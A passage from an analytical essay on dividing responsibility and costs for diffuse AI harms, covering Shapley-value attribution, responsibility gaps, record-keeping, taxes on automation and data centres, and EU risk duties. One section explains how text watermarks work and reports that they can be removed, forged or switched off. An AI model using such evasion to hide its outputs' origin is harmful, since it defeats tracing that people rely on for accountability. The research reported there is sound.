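| Shapley value (rounded) | 31.7 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 60 |

### What each rule assumes

Proportional shares divide the harm according to how much text each firm sold, much as courts do when they make companies pay damages by market share. The rule requires only the three volumes, but it assumes that every unit of text contributes equally to the harm, even though fact-checkers could have handled everything C sold if the other firms had sold nothing.

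Leave-one-out attributes 50 to A, because without A 50 units of text would remain and the harm would fall from 60 to 10. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, warns that such comparisons can mislead when several people contribute to a result. Here the three firms' amounts add up to 100, because each calculation assumes the other two firms have already used up the fact-checkers' capacity.

Calculating the harm each firm would cause if it acted alone makes the opposite error and attributes too little harm. It counts the fact-checkers' whole capacity against each firm separately, so A causes only ten units of harm, B and C cause none, and no firm pays for the other 50.

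The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, accounts for exactly the whole harm. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) defines it as the average amount that someone adds when the participants arrive in random order. Three firms can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Harm A adds | Harm B adds | Harm C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 30 | 20 |
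| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **31.7** | **16.7** | **11.7** |

Averaging assumes that every order is equally valid. If A entered the market years before the others, its lawyers could argue for the top row, in which A pays only 10. That would favour established firms, though B and C would have entered after the harm had begun.

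Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, propose the rule for courts. They argue that a wrongdoer should pay at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm its presence added, which for A means between 10 and 50. Proportional shares also meet that test here, but the economist Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value meets all three of the following conditions. The shares must add up to the whole harm. Firms that add the same harm to every combination of other firms must pay the same. And if circumstances change so that a firm adds at least as much harm to every combination as before, its share must not fall.

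A judge may also want to charge a careless company more than a careful one. Ferey and Dehez allow for this with weights. If two wrongdoers act one after the other, and *w* is the second one's share of the blame, then:

first pays = initial harm + (1 − *w*) × added harm

second pays = *w* × added harm

Suppose a blog publishes an accusation that a chatbot invented, which costs the victim $20,000, and a newspaper copies it without checking, which costs the victim another $80,000. With equal weights, the blog pays $60,000 and the newspaper $40,000. The blog shares the second loss because the newspaper could not have copied the accusation if the blog had not published it. If the judge thinks the newspaper was three times as much at fault as the blog, *w* is 0.75, and the newspaper pays $60,000 and the blog $40,000.

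One weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on what counts as a separate firm. If A split into two companies that each sold 25 units, together they would pay 30 instead of 31.7, although the text and the harm would be the same. Another weakness is that the calculation requires the harm for every combination of firms. Three firms have eight combinations, counting the one with no firms, but the number for 200 countries has 61 digits. *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (2025) therefore divides global warming among 15 groups instead of individual countries. For losses that spread along chains of firms, *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut.

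### When the choice of rule matters

For global warming, the choice of attribution method makes little difference. *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* finds that leave-one-out shares, which measure how much less warming there would be without each emitter, add up to about 3% less than the total, because a tonne of methane causes less warming when the air already contains more of it. The gap is larger for countries with a lot of cattle and little industry, and reaches 8% to 14% for a set of countries and groups that includes New Zealand and Uruguay. *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, by Trudinger and Enting, tested seven methods and found that their results typically differed by no more than a few percent. Damage is harder to divide than warming. *National Attribution of Historical Climate Damages* warns against inferring a country's responsibility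 for damage directly from its contribution to warming, partly because heat costs hot regions more.

In the invented example, A's share ranges from 10 to 50 across the four rules, entirely because of the fact-checkers' limit. If every unit of text did one unit of harm from the start, all four rules would give 50, 30 and 20. The choice of rule therefore matters most for harms with thresholds or strong interactions, such as the junior post lost to both tight money and an AI tool.

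The right rule also depends on what someone wants to know. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If the five share the credit equally, joining counts as saving 20 lives, which is more than ten. But if the fifth person joins, the ten others die and no more miners are saved, so leave-one-out correctly values joining at zero.

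Firm A should also use leave-one-out when deciding whether to withdraw its product, because that figure estimates how much harm the withdrawal would prevent. A court dividing a bill, however, needs shares that add up to 60.

### If a rival would have supplied the same service

The leave-one-out figures assume that B and C would not have sold any more text if A had withdrawn. If they had taken over all of A's customers, the total would still be 100 units and the harm 60, so A's effect would be zero. The same could be true of B and C, in which case no firm would account for any of the harm. If rivals replaced only part of A's text, A's effect would be between zero and its leave-one-out figure. For example, if they replaced 60%, the total would be 80 units and A would account for 20 units of harm.

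A different sharing rule doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez consider harms that would have happened even if any one of the wrongdoers had been absent. They apply the Shapley value, which charges each wrongdoer the average harm it adds across every order in which the wrongdoers could arrive. If any single firm could serve the whole market, whichever arrived first would add all 60 units of harm, so each firm would owe 20. C would owe as much as A despite selling less than half as much text. The limits Ferey and Dehez set on each firm's share would also contradict each other, since each firm should pay at least 60 and at most nothing.

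An AI developer could argue in its defence that nobody is worse off because of its product, since its customers would have bought a similar model elsewhere, perhaps from a company with weaker safeguards. This has some force, because a careful firm may do more harm than good by withdrawing if a careless one takes its place. But the developer has a reason to exaggerate how easily others could replace it. A rival's model might have arrived later, cost more or worked less well, and the developer's own success may have drawn the rival into the market.

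Even if each firm could prove that another would have replaced it, they could all use the same defence, and the victims would have nobody to blame. In Parfit's version of the problem, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. Parfit accepts this but argues that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he includes only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If any one firm could serve the whole market, that group is all three firms, A, B and C.

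The test is less clear without replacement. A and B could prevent all the harm by withdrawing together, but so could A and C, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four.

Parfit later changed his mind in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), which argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does, because we can judge each act by its expected effects. On this view, a firm cannot treat likely replacement as certain. If there is a 10% chance that nobody would replace A's text, A's withdrawal would prevent an expected five units of harm. Firms that agree in advance to go ahead also make one another more likely to do so, and Parfit thinks such an agreement can itself be wrong. But if a firm had good reason to be certain that rivals would replace it, and had made no such agreement,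 the effects of its conduct alone would not make that conduct wrong.

In *Causeless complicity* (2007), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that someone can share in a wrong without making a difference to it. He points out that a person can be an accomplice to a burglary by supplying spare tools in case the burglar's own break. His main example is the US government lawyers who wrote memos defending abusive interrogations that would probably have happened anyway. John Gardner, another legal philosopher, disagrees and holds that accomplices do make a difference, even when the crime would seemingly have gone ahead without them.

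Kutz's account fits a developer that deliberately helps a customer spread false stories. It fits competing developers less well, because an accomplice helps or encourages someone else's wrong, and developer B does nothing to help developer A sell text. It also barely applies to lost jobs, because an employer that hires fewer graduates ordinarily commits no wrong in which a developer could be complicit.

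### Developer, newspaper and reporter

An analyst can count the three invented firms' contributions in one unit because the firms sell the same thing, but the companies and people along a supply chain do different things. Suppose a newspaper gives its reporters an AI writing tool and stops checking their articles. A reporter asks the tool for a story, the model invents a quotation, and the newspaper prints it. The quotation would not have appeared if the developer had built a more reliable model, if the newspaper had kept its checks, or if the reporter had phoned the person quoted.

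The harm would not have happened without the developer, the deployer and the user, so leave-one-out attribution assigns all of it to each of them, for a total of 300%. A rule that measures the harm each would have caused alone assigns them nothing. Dividing the harm proportionally would require a common unit for a model's errors and a reporter's carelessness. The Shapley value gives each party a third, but each share falls to a quarter if the analyst also includes the company that rented out the servers.

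Real chains can be longer. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list, and a syndication company had supplied it to the newspaper.

Dividing a harm equally is hard to defend because each party's share then depends on how many parties are listed, so the division has to rest mostly on how much each party was at fault. If a newspaper printed a quotation that an AI model had invented, a judge would want to know how often the model invents quotations, what the developer told its customers about the problem, and whether the reporter broke the newspaper's rules.

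Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible in such a case. On a common view, people are morally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The developer knew nothing about this article, and the reporter could not see how the model produced the quotation. If nobody meets both conditions, the result is a "responsibility gap".

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "responsible" that this argument can blur: causing something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. The gap concerns moral responsibility, so the reporter would still have helped cause the error and still have had a duty to check the quotation.

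Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents can reasonably ask the driver to explain what happened, and he would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault.

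Many of the people who build, test, sell and use an AI system will meet both conditions. Each can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, so adding more people does not reduce anyone's responsibility. Kiener acknowledges that this creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold so many people answerable and unfair to single out a few.

Kiener's argument seems right about the invented quotation, but it can't determine how to divide compensation among the parties, since a person either is answerable or isn't. It is also less convincing for some diffuse harms. A developer plausibly has an obligation to guard against false quotations, but it is much less clear that the developer must guard against its customers hiring fewer graduates. Without that obligation, Kiener's conditions do not make the developer answerable for the lost jobs.

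### The records a split would need

Answerable people owe an explanation, and a useful explanation needs records. Three kinds would matter most:

| Record | Who could keep it | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The developer or the company hosting the model | How much people use each model, and for what |
| The model behind a text | The developer, the deployer or an outside investigator | Whose model produced a particular falsehood |
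| Deployer records | The newspaper or employer | What staff asked for, what they checked and who approved the result |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls a complete record of this kind a "decision–action lineage". It would run from the source data through the model's output to a decision, an action and its effect, with an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another.

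Developers publish far too little data for anyone to calculate their market shares. OpenAI reports weekly users, while Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Even two token counts are hard to compare, because models divide text differently and some generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. EU law requires online platforms and search engines to publish user numbers every six months, but these do not show how much text went into news articles or job screening. Anthropic and OpenAI have published research on what people use their chatbots for, but each company chose its own sample and categories.

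A developer that stores its model's outputs can search them for a disputed passage. But developers delete many of these records, which contain private conversations. OpenAI's standard policy has been to keep logs from business software built on its models for up to 30 days, and some customers arrange for it to keep none.

A watermark could identify a model without stored conversations. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a different division after each word, and the model slightly favours green words. An ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a passage contains 130:

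(130 − 100)/7.07 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations

Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary passages would reach that level. If an editor replaces half the words, the expected number of green words falls to about 115, or 2.1 standard deviations above the average. About one ordinary passage in 50 would reach that number. The actual loss would be greater, because changing a word also changes which words count as green after it. Watermarks are also weak in short passages and in factual answers that leave the model little choice of words.

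Google adds a watermark called SynthID to text from its Gemini assistant. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but not released it, and that people could defeat it by having another model reword the text. Watermarks can also be forged, which could make one developer pay for harm caused by another's text. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could learn enough about leading watermarks to remove or imitate them for less than $50.

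The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible. Publishers must tell readers when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Many AI-generated newspaper articles would therefore carry no visible label.

Investigators can also try to identify a model from its writing style. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that correctly identified, about 97% of the time, which of five chatbots had written a response. Accuracy would probably be lower for real articles, which could come from a model outside the five or from several models and an editor. But researchers can still estimate each model's share of a large collection of articles if they know how often the classifier confuses one model with another.

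Open-weight models are the hardest to trace because their developers publish the trained model and anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer can count some downloads, but one copy might serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Whoever runs the model can usually turn off a watermark that the software adds, and retraining can weaken one built into the model. A company that hosts the model for others may keep logs, but a private user has no need to.

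If the invented firm C published an open-weight model and nobody could trace its text, proportional shares based on the traceable text would charge A 37.5 and B 22.5. C would pay nothing, and A and B would pay more because they kept better records. Open release also complicates leave-one-out because copies keep working after the developer withdraws the model. An analyst must therefore decide whether to remove the original release or only the developer's later support for it.

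Deployers' records would help settle who was at fault. Once the relevant duties take effect, the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems, including many recruitment tools, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A newspaper's writing tool would not ordinarily count as high-risk. Six months is also short for harms that may take years to appear.

Even with perfect records showing that A, B and C supplied 50, 30 and 20 units, someone would still have to use evidence about the harm itself to estimate how much text the fact-checkers could handle. If the limit were 70 units instead of 40, the harm would be 30, and the Shapley value would assign 11.7 each to A and B, although A sold two-thirds more text than B.

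## Setting a price or a duty without full attribution

A government can act before anyone has worked out each company's share of a harm. It can tax an activity that probably causes harm, or require companies to look for harm and reduce it. A tax or duty usually requires less evidence than a claim for damages, but a badly chosen one can cause harm too.

### A tax equal to the damage

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets produce too much of something when part of its cost falls on outsiders. A Pigouvian tax charges for each unit the marginal external damage, which is the harm that one more unit does to people outside the transaction. If each tonne of soot from a factory ruins $10 worth of its neighbours' crops, the tax is $10 a tonne. The factory will fit a filter if that costs less than $10 for each tonne removed; otherwise it will pay the tax.

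The tax does not require anyone to work out which firm caused which harm, because every firm pays the same rate. In the hypothetical market for AI-written articles, the fact-checkers are already at full capacity, so each additional unit of text does one more unit of harm. If a unit of harm costs $1, the tax is $1 per unit of text, and firms A, B and C pay $50, $30 and $20. They pay $100 in total for $60 of harm because the tax is meant to influence each firm's next decision rather than match the victims' losses.

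The rate for a tax on AI-written articles would be difficult to set because it requires a figure for the damage per article. That figure is missing, so counts of AI text can't be converted into a measure of harm. Even for carbon dioxide, economists disagree about the damage per tonne because they disagree about damage functions.

An error in the rate matters less if the rate is too low than if it is far too high. In the simplest case, where the damage per unit is constant and sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, the share of the avoidable loss that remains after the tax is:

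remaining loss = ((rate charged − correct rate) / correct rate)²

A tax at half the correct rate removes all but a quarter of the loss, while a tax at twice the correct rate removes none of it, because the useful activity it prevents is worth as much as the damage it avoids. Any higher rate is worse than no tax. A government that is confident there is some damage but unsure how much therefore has a reason to start with a low rate.

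### Losses that pass through prices

Some economists would object to taxing AI for destroying jobs even if they knew exactly how many it had destroyed. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain the traditional distinction behind this view. A technological externality affects other people directly, as soot affects crops, while a pecuniary externality affects them only through prices.

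Price changes help some people and hurt others. Suppose translators sell 1,000 translations a year at $100 each, and AI lowers the price to $90. On those 1,000 translations, the translators lose $10,000 and their customers save the same amount. A tax that stopped the price from falling would protect the translators at their customers' expense. This is why many economists do not count ordinary job displacement as an externality, however badly it affects the people who lose their jobs. Much of the increase in PJM's electricity capacity bill is a similar transfer, from households to the owners of power plants.

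The gains and losses cancel only if markets are competitive and prices reflect the full costs to society. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that price effects can change total welfare when people lack information or cannot insure themselves against a risk, which they think is true of practically every economy. For example, a young translator can't buy insurance against AI making the skill worthless. In such an economy, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off, provided the government compensates the losers.

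Existing taxes can also keep the gains and losses from cancelling out. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year, of which $15,000 goes to the government in taxes and $45,000 to the clerk. The clerk's best alternative is to care for a parent at home, which is worth almost $45,000 to the family. Software that does the same work costs $55,000. The employer saves $5,000 by buying it and the clerk is hardly worse off, but the government loses $15,000, so society loses about $10,000. If the clerk found another job at the same pay, the government would lose no tax revenue.

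Greenwald and Stiglitz show that when a government already taxes one good, a small tax on its substitutes raises welfare, and so does a small subsidy for goods that people use alongside it. Most governments tax labour, so the same reasoning would support a small tax on AI that replaces workers and a small subsidy for AI that makes them more productive. To apply this rule, a government would have to tell the two kinds of AI apart, but wouldn't need to know how many jobs AI had eliminated.

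### When laid-off workers stop spending

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, propose another reason firms might automate too much. People who lose their jobs buy less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to firms other than the one that dismissed them.

Their model has one industry made up of identical firms, each of which chooses what share of its tasks to automate. AI does a task for less than a worker's wage, but each additional task is harder to automate than the last. Laid-off workers recover only part of their income. Workers spend some of their income on the industry's products, while the firms' owners spend none of theirs on them. Every firm can foresee all of this. The spending that the industry loses for each automated task is:

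lost demand = wage × share of income not recovered × share of income spent in the industry

If the wage is $100, workers recover 20% of their lost income, and they spend half their income in the industry, then each automated task costs the industry $40 in sales. Ten firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automates loses $4 and its nine rivals together lose $36.

Suppose AI does each task for $40, a saving of $60, and the cost of fitting it into the firm's work rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Before fitting costs, a firm acting alone saves $60 and loses $4 in sales for each task it automates, so it continues until the fitting cost reaches $56, at 56% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $40 in sales lost across all of them and stop at 20%. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit is $2 per task higher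 at 20% and about $4.50 lower at 56%. Workers lose 16% of their income at the lower level of automation and 45% at the higher one.

The firms can't solve this with a voluntary agreement, because each does better by automating no matter what the others do. The gap widens as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would bear the whole $40 and stop at 20%. A tax of $36 per automated task would also bring the ten firms back to 20%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the amount of automation, since neither affects what a firm gains by automating one more task. Retraining would help by raising the share of income that workers recover.

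One weakness of the basic model is that it leaves out customers' gain from lower prices. The firms produce as much as before but sell it at a lower price, so other people buy the goods that laid-off workers no longer buy, and pay less for them. Part of the firms' loss is therefore a pecuniary effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a version of this for AI that raises output, saying that their welfare measure then understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

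A more general objection is that the money saved on wages does not disappear. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) made this point before the model appeared, in criticising an investment firm's similar story of economic collapse. It points out that every dollar of output is income to someone. Owners spend part of that income and save the rest, and their savings can pay for investment, such as new data centres. Lower prices also leave customers with more to spend on other things.

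Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners buy different goods, and that firms making mass-market goods cannot quickly switch to making the goods those owners buy. They accept that falling interest rates would normally turn the owners' extra savings into other people's spending. But rates can't fall much further once they are near zero, and workers whose income has fallen permanently can't borrow to keep spending.

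The effect of automation may therefore depend on the central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a whole economy in which firms also ignore the demand they destroy. In their model, automation can cause a slump if policymakers do nothing, but it produces a boom and eventually raises workers' consumption if the central bank keeps everyone employed. The central bank may have to accept higher inflation at first, and it may later run out of room to cut interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would support workers' incomes and lower firms' costs.

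The correct tax is also hard to calculate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that setting the rate takes only industry-level data, but that includes the share of lost income that laid-off workers will recover. If the workers in the example recovered 60% instead of 20%, the correct tax would fall from $36 to $18. If they moved to jobs that paid 10% more, it would become a subsidy of $4.50. Workers displaced in the past have mostly suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, which favours a tax, but no one has measured the share recovered by workers displaced by AI.

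Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the model identifies a vulnerability, not an existing crisis, and that layoffs have not reached the scale at which the effect would be visible. The payroll studies support this, showing at most a small effect on total employment. If profits fell across an industry while its firms laid off large numbers of people, that would be a clear warning sign, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits.

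### Whether to subtract the benefits

Whether to subtract AI's benefits from its harms depends on the decision being made. A regulator setting a Pigouvian tax should subtract only benefits to outsiders, such as people whose devices became safer when AI tools found bugs in curl, because customers already weigh the benefits they pay for when they decide to buy. A government considering a ban has to count every benefit, since a ban would remove them all. A court compensating an injured person would not normally reduce the award to account for strangers' gains.

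Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a chatbot saves a million customers $10 each and costs 100 call-centre workers $50,000 each. The customers gain $10 million and the workers lose $5 million, so the chatbot passes the test. But the workers still lose unless somebody compensates them, and $50,000 matters far more to one of them than $10 does to a customer. When Greenwald and Stiglitz say a tax could make everyone better off, they assume the government makes such payments and leave aside whether politicians would do so.

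The weight given to each group can matter more than the evidence, and no payroll study can determine the right weight. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let a planner put some weight on workers' income and the rest on profits. In the ten-firm example, a planner who cares only about profits would automate 20% of tasks. With a tenth of the weight on workers' income, the figure falls to 11%, and with a fifth it falls to zero.

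A legislature has a better claim to make that choice than an economist or an AI company, because voters can remove its members, but it may still choose badly. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies are well organised and can lobby for exemptions, while the workers and residents a tax should help are scattered. It also makes little sense to subtract gains from losses of a different kind, because there is no accepted rate at which cheaper customer service makes up for a less trustworthy election.

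### Matching a tax to a harm

Faivre and Cen list two aims for a tax besides discouraging harm: sharing AI's gains with the people it harms and funding regulators. Neither aim requires an estimate of marginal damage. A government could tax AI companies' profits to fund retraining without showing how many jobs AI had eliminated, although such a tax would give employers little reason to keep their staff.

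Faivre and Cen then consider which activities a government could tax for each harm:

| Harm | Possible tax base | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity and water bills | Electricity and water used by data centres | A litre of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one |
| Lost jobs and lost payroll tax | Purchases of AI services, by token or by price | It also taxes AI that helps workers, and misses models that firms build for themselves |
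| Lost income for writers and artists | Human-made material used for training | It doesn't reveal whose income fell |
| Diffuse harms from very large models | Profits above a normal level | It charges for good and bad uses alike |

Small differences in the design of a tax or tax credit would change how companies behave. A tax on electricity use encourages data centres to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to forecast their needs accurately. If a government gave AI developers a tax credit based on how much they paid artists, the developers might sign a few large licensing deals. If the credit depended on how many artists they paid, they might make many tiny payments. A tax on renting computers would encourage big companies to build their own data centres.

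Virginia has come closest to such a tax in the United States. In 2026 its lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen say appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. This kind of tax needs little evidence beyond meter readings. But it may charge the wrong amount, because an extra kilowatt-hour costs other customers much more when the grid is short of power. It also taxes data centre work unrelated to AI. Virginia's lawmakers have little reason to set a rate that reflects the cost to New Jersey, which shares Virginia's capacity auction.

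Ohio's utility regulator addressed a narrower problem, which is that utilities build power lines for data centres that may use less electricity than they predicted, and other customers can end up paying for the unused capacity. Large data centres in Ohio must now pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Charges can be calculated from the contract and metered use, without estimating damage. If the percentage is too high, it could drive away data centres that would have covered their costs, and if it is too low, households still bear some of the risk.

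The main federal proposals would share AI's gains instead of pricing a harm. Senator Bernie Sanders' American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares that would go into a public fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, financed by technology firms, for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. These proposals mostly avoid the problem of attribution, but lawmakers would have to define an AI company. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government could rely on companies' own advertising, which would at least discourage them from exaggerating their use of AI.

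A tax is unsuitable for some harms, even measurable ones. If a government charged employers $1,000 for each applicant their software rejected because of race, an employer could treat discrimination as a business expense. Faivre and Cen think putting a price on such a violation wrongly implies that some amount of it is acceptable, and they object to pricing privacy violations for the same reason. A prohibition makes more sense in these cases, though someone still has to detect each violation.

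### Charging for past emissions

Vermont and New York have passed laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage without a trial over each flood or heatwave. These climate superfund laws are named after the US programme that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste. Vermont's became law in May 2024 and New York's that December. Both cover companies responsible for more than one billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, counted from 1995 in Vermont and from 2000 in New York. The states do not have to prove that a company was careless.

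New York's law sets the total at $75 billion over 25 years and divides it among companies in proportion to their shares of emissions. A company with a tenth of the covered emissions would owe $7.5 billion. Vermont's law instead requires the state treasurer to estimate what the emissions have cost the state.

Business groups sued Vermont over its law in December 2024, a group of states led by West Virginia sued New York over its law in February 2025, and the US Justice Department sued both states in May 2025. A central argument is that federal law bars states from charging companies for worldwide emissions. The US Supreme Court's ruling in Boulder's case could affect the outcome because that case concerns a similar question.

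These laws still need an emissions inventory, and Vermont's also needs an estimate of damage in the state. New York's law avoids that estimate, but legislators chose its $75 billion total, which could be well above or below the damage the companies caused. Neither charge can reduce past emissions, although it might make companies more careful in the future. A similar law for AI would have trouble finding an equivalent to the emissions inventory, because a charge based on tokens could fall mainly on harmless uses.

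### Duties to assess and reduce risks

The European Union requires some large companies to look for diffuse harms before anyone has proved they exist. Its Digital Services Act applies the strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, they must assess "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to elections, public debate, mental health and fundamental rights. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

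The AI Act places similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". But the voluntary code of practice that many developers follow singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last of these could cover some damage to public debate, but not job losses.

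Under both laws, regulators need evidence that a risk is plausible and that the company's response is reasonable, but they do not need to show what share of any harm the company caused. Companies may produce thorough reports and change very little. A company knows its own systems best, but it has an interest in finding that its risks are small. An auditor who has no measure of public debate can check the company's procedures more easily than its results. A platform may also overreact and remove lawful political posts because that is the easiest way to show that it has acted.

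The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act illustrates how much easier specific rules are to enforce. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading account verification, a poor public record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Investigators could establish each violation without estimating X's effect on public debate.

### Public monitoring and rights of access

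Under environmental law, public bodies do some of the measuring instead of leaving it all to polluters or to people who fall ill. They monitor air quality whether or not anybody has complained, and governments often have to study a large project's effects and invite comments before they approve it. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that most European countries have joined, the public can also request environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court.

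Smuha proposes an equivalent of each for AI. Companies or agencies would have to carry out impact assessments that the public could comment on. Independent monitors would collect and publish information about AI's effects on society. People would also have the right to obtain information, take part in public decisions about AI and go to court, without first showing that AI had harmed them personally.

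The proposals address the obstacles that Smuha finds in the present system. If a public monitor tested recruitment software, rejected applicants would not have to discover its faults for themselves. If a civic group could sue over a risk to elections, it would not matter that each voter's loss was too small to justify a case. One user's consent to a chatbot's data collection would not remove anyone else's right to object.

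A monitor would still need access to companies' records and a consistent way of measuring the harm. It would have to start early, because it couldn't later collect figures from before a technology spread. Without a comparison group, it might also blame AI for a decline that had other causes. Organised groups are more likely to respond to impact assessments and consultations than the unemployed graduates or casual readers whom a decision might affect most.

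The right to sue without a personal injury carries the greatest risk of error, because it removes a requirement that keeps weak cases out of court. A judge could limit that risk by letting uninjured groups enforce specific duties, such as publishing an assessment or giving researchers data, while still requiring proof of causation before ordering a company to pay damages.
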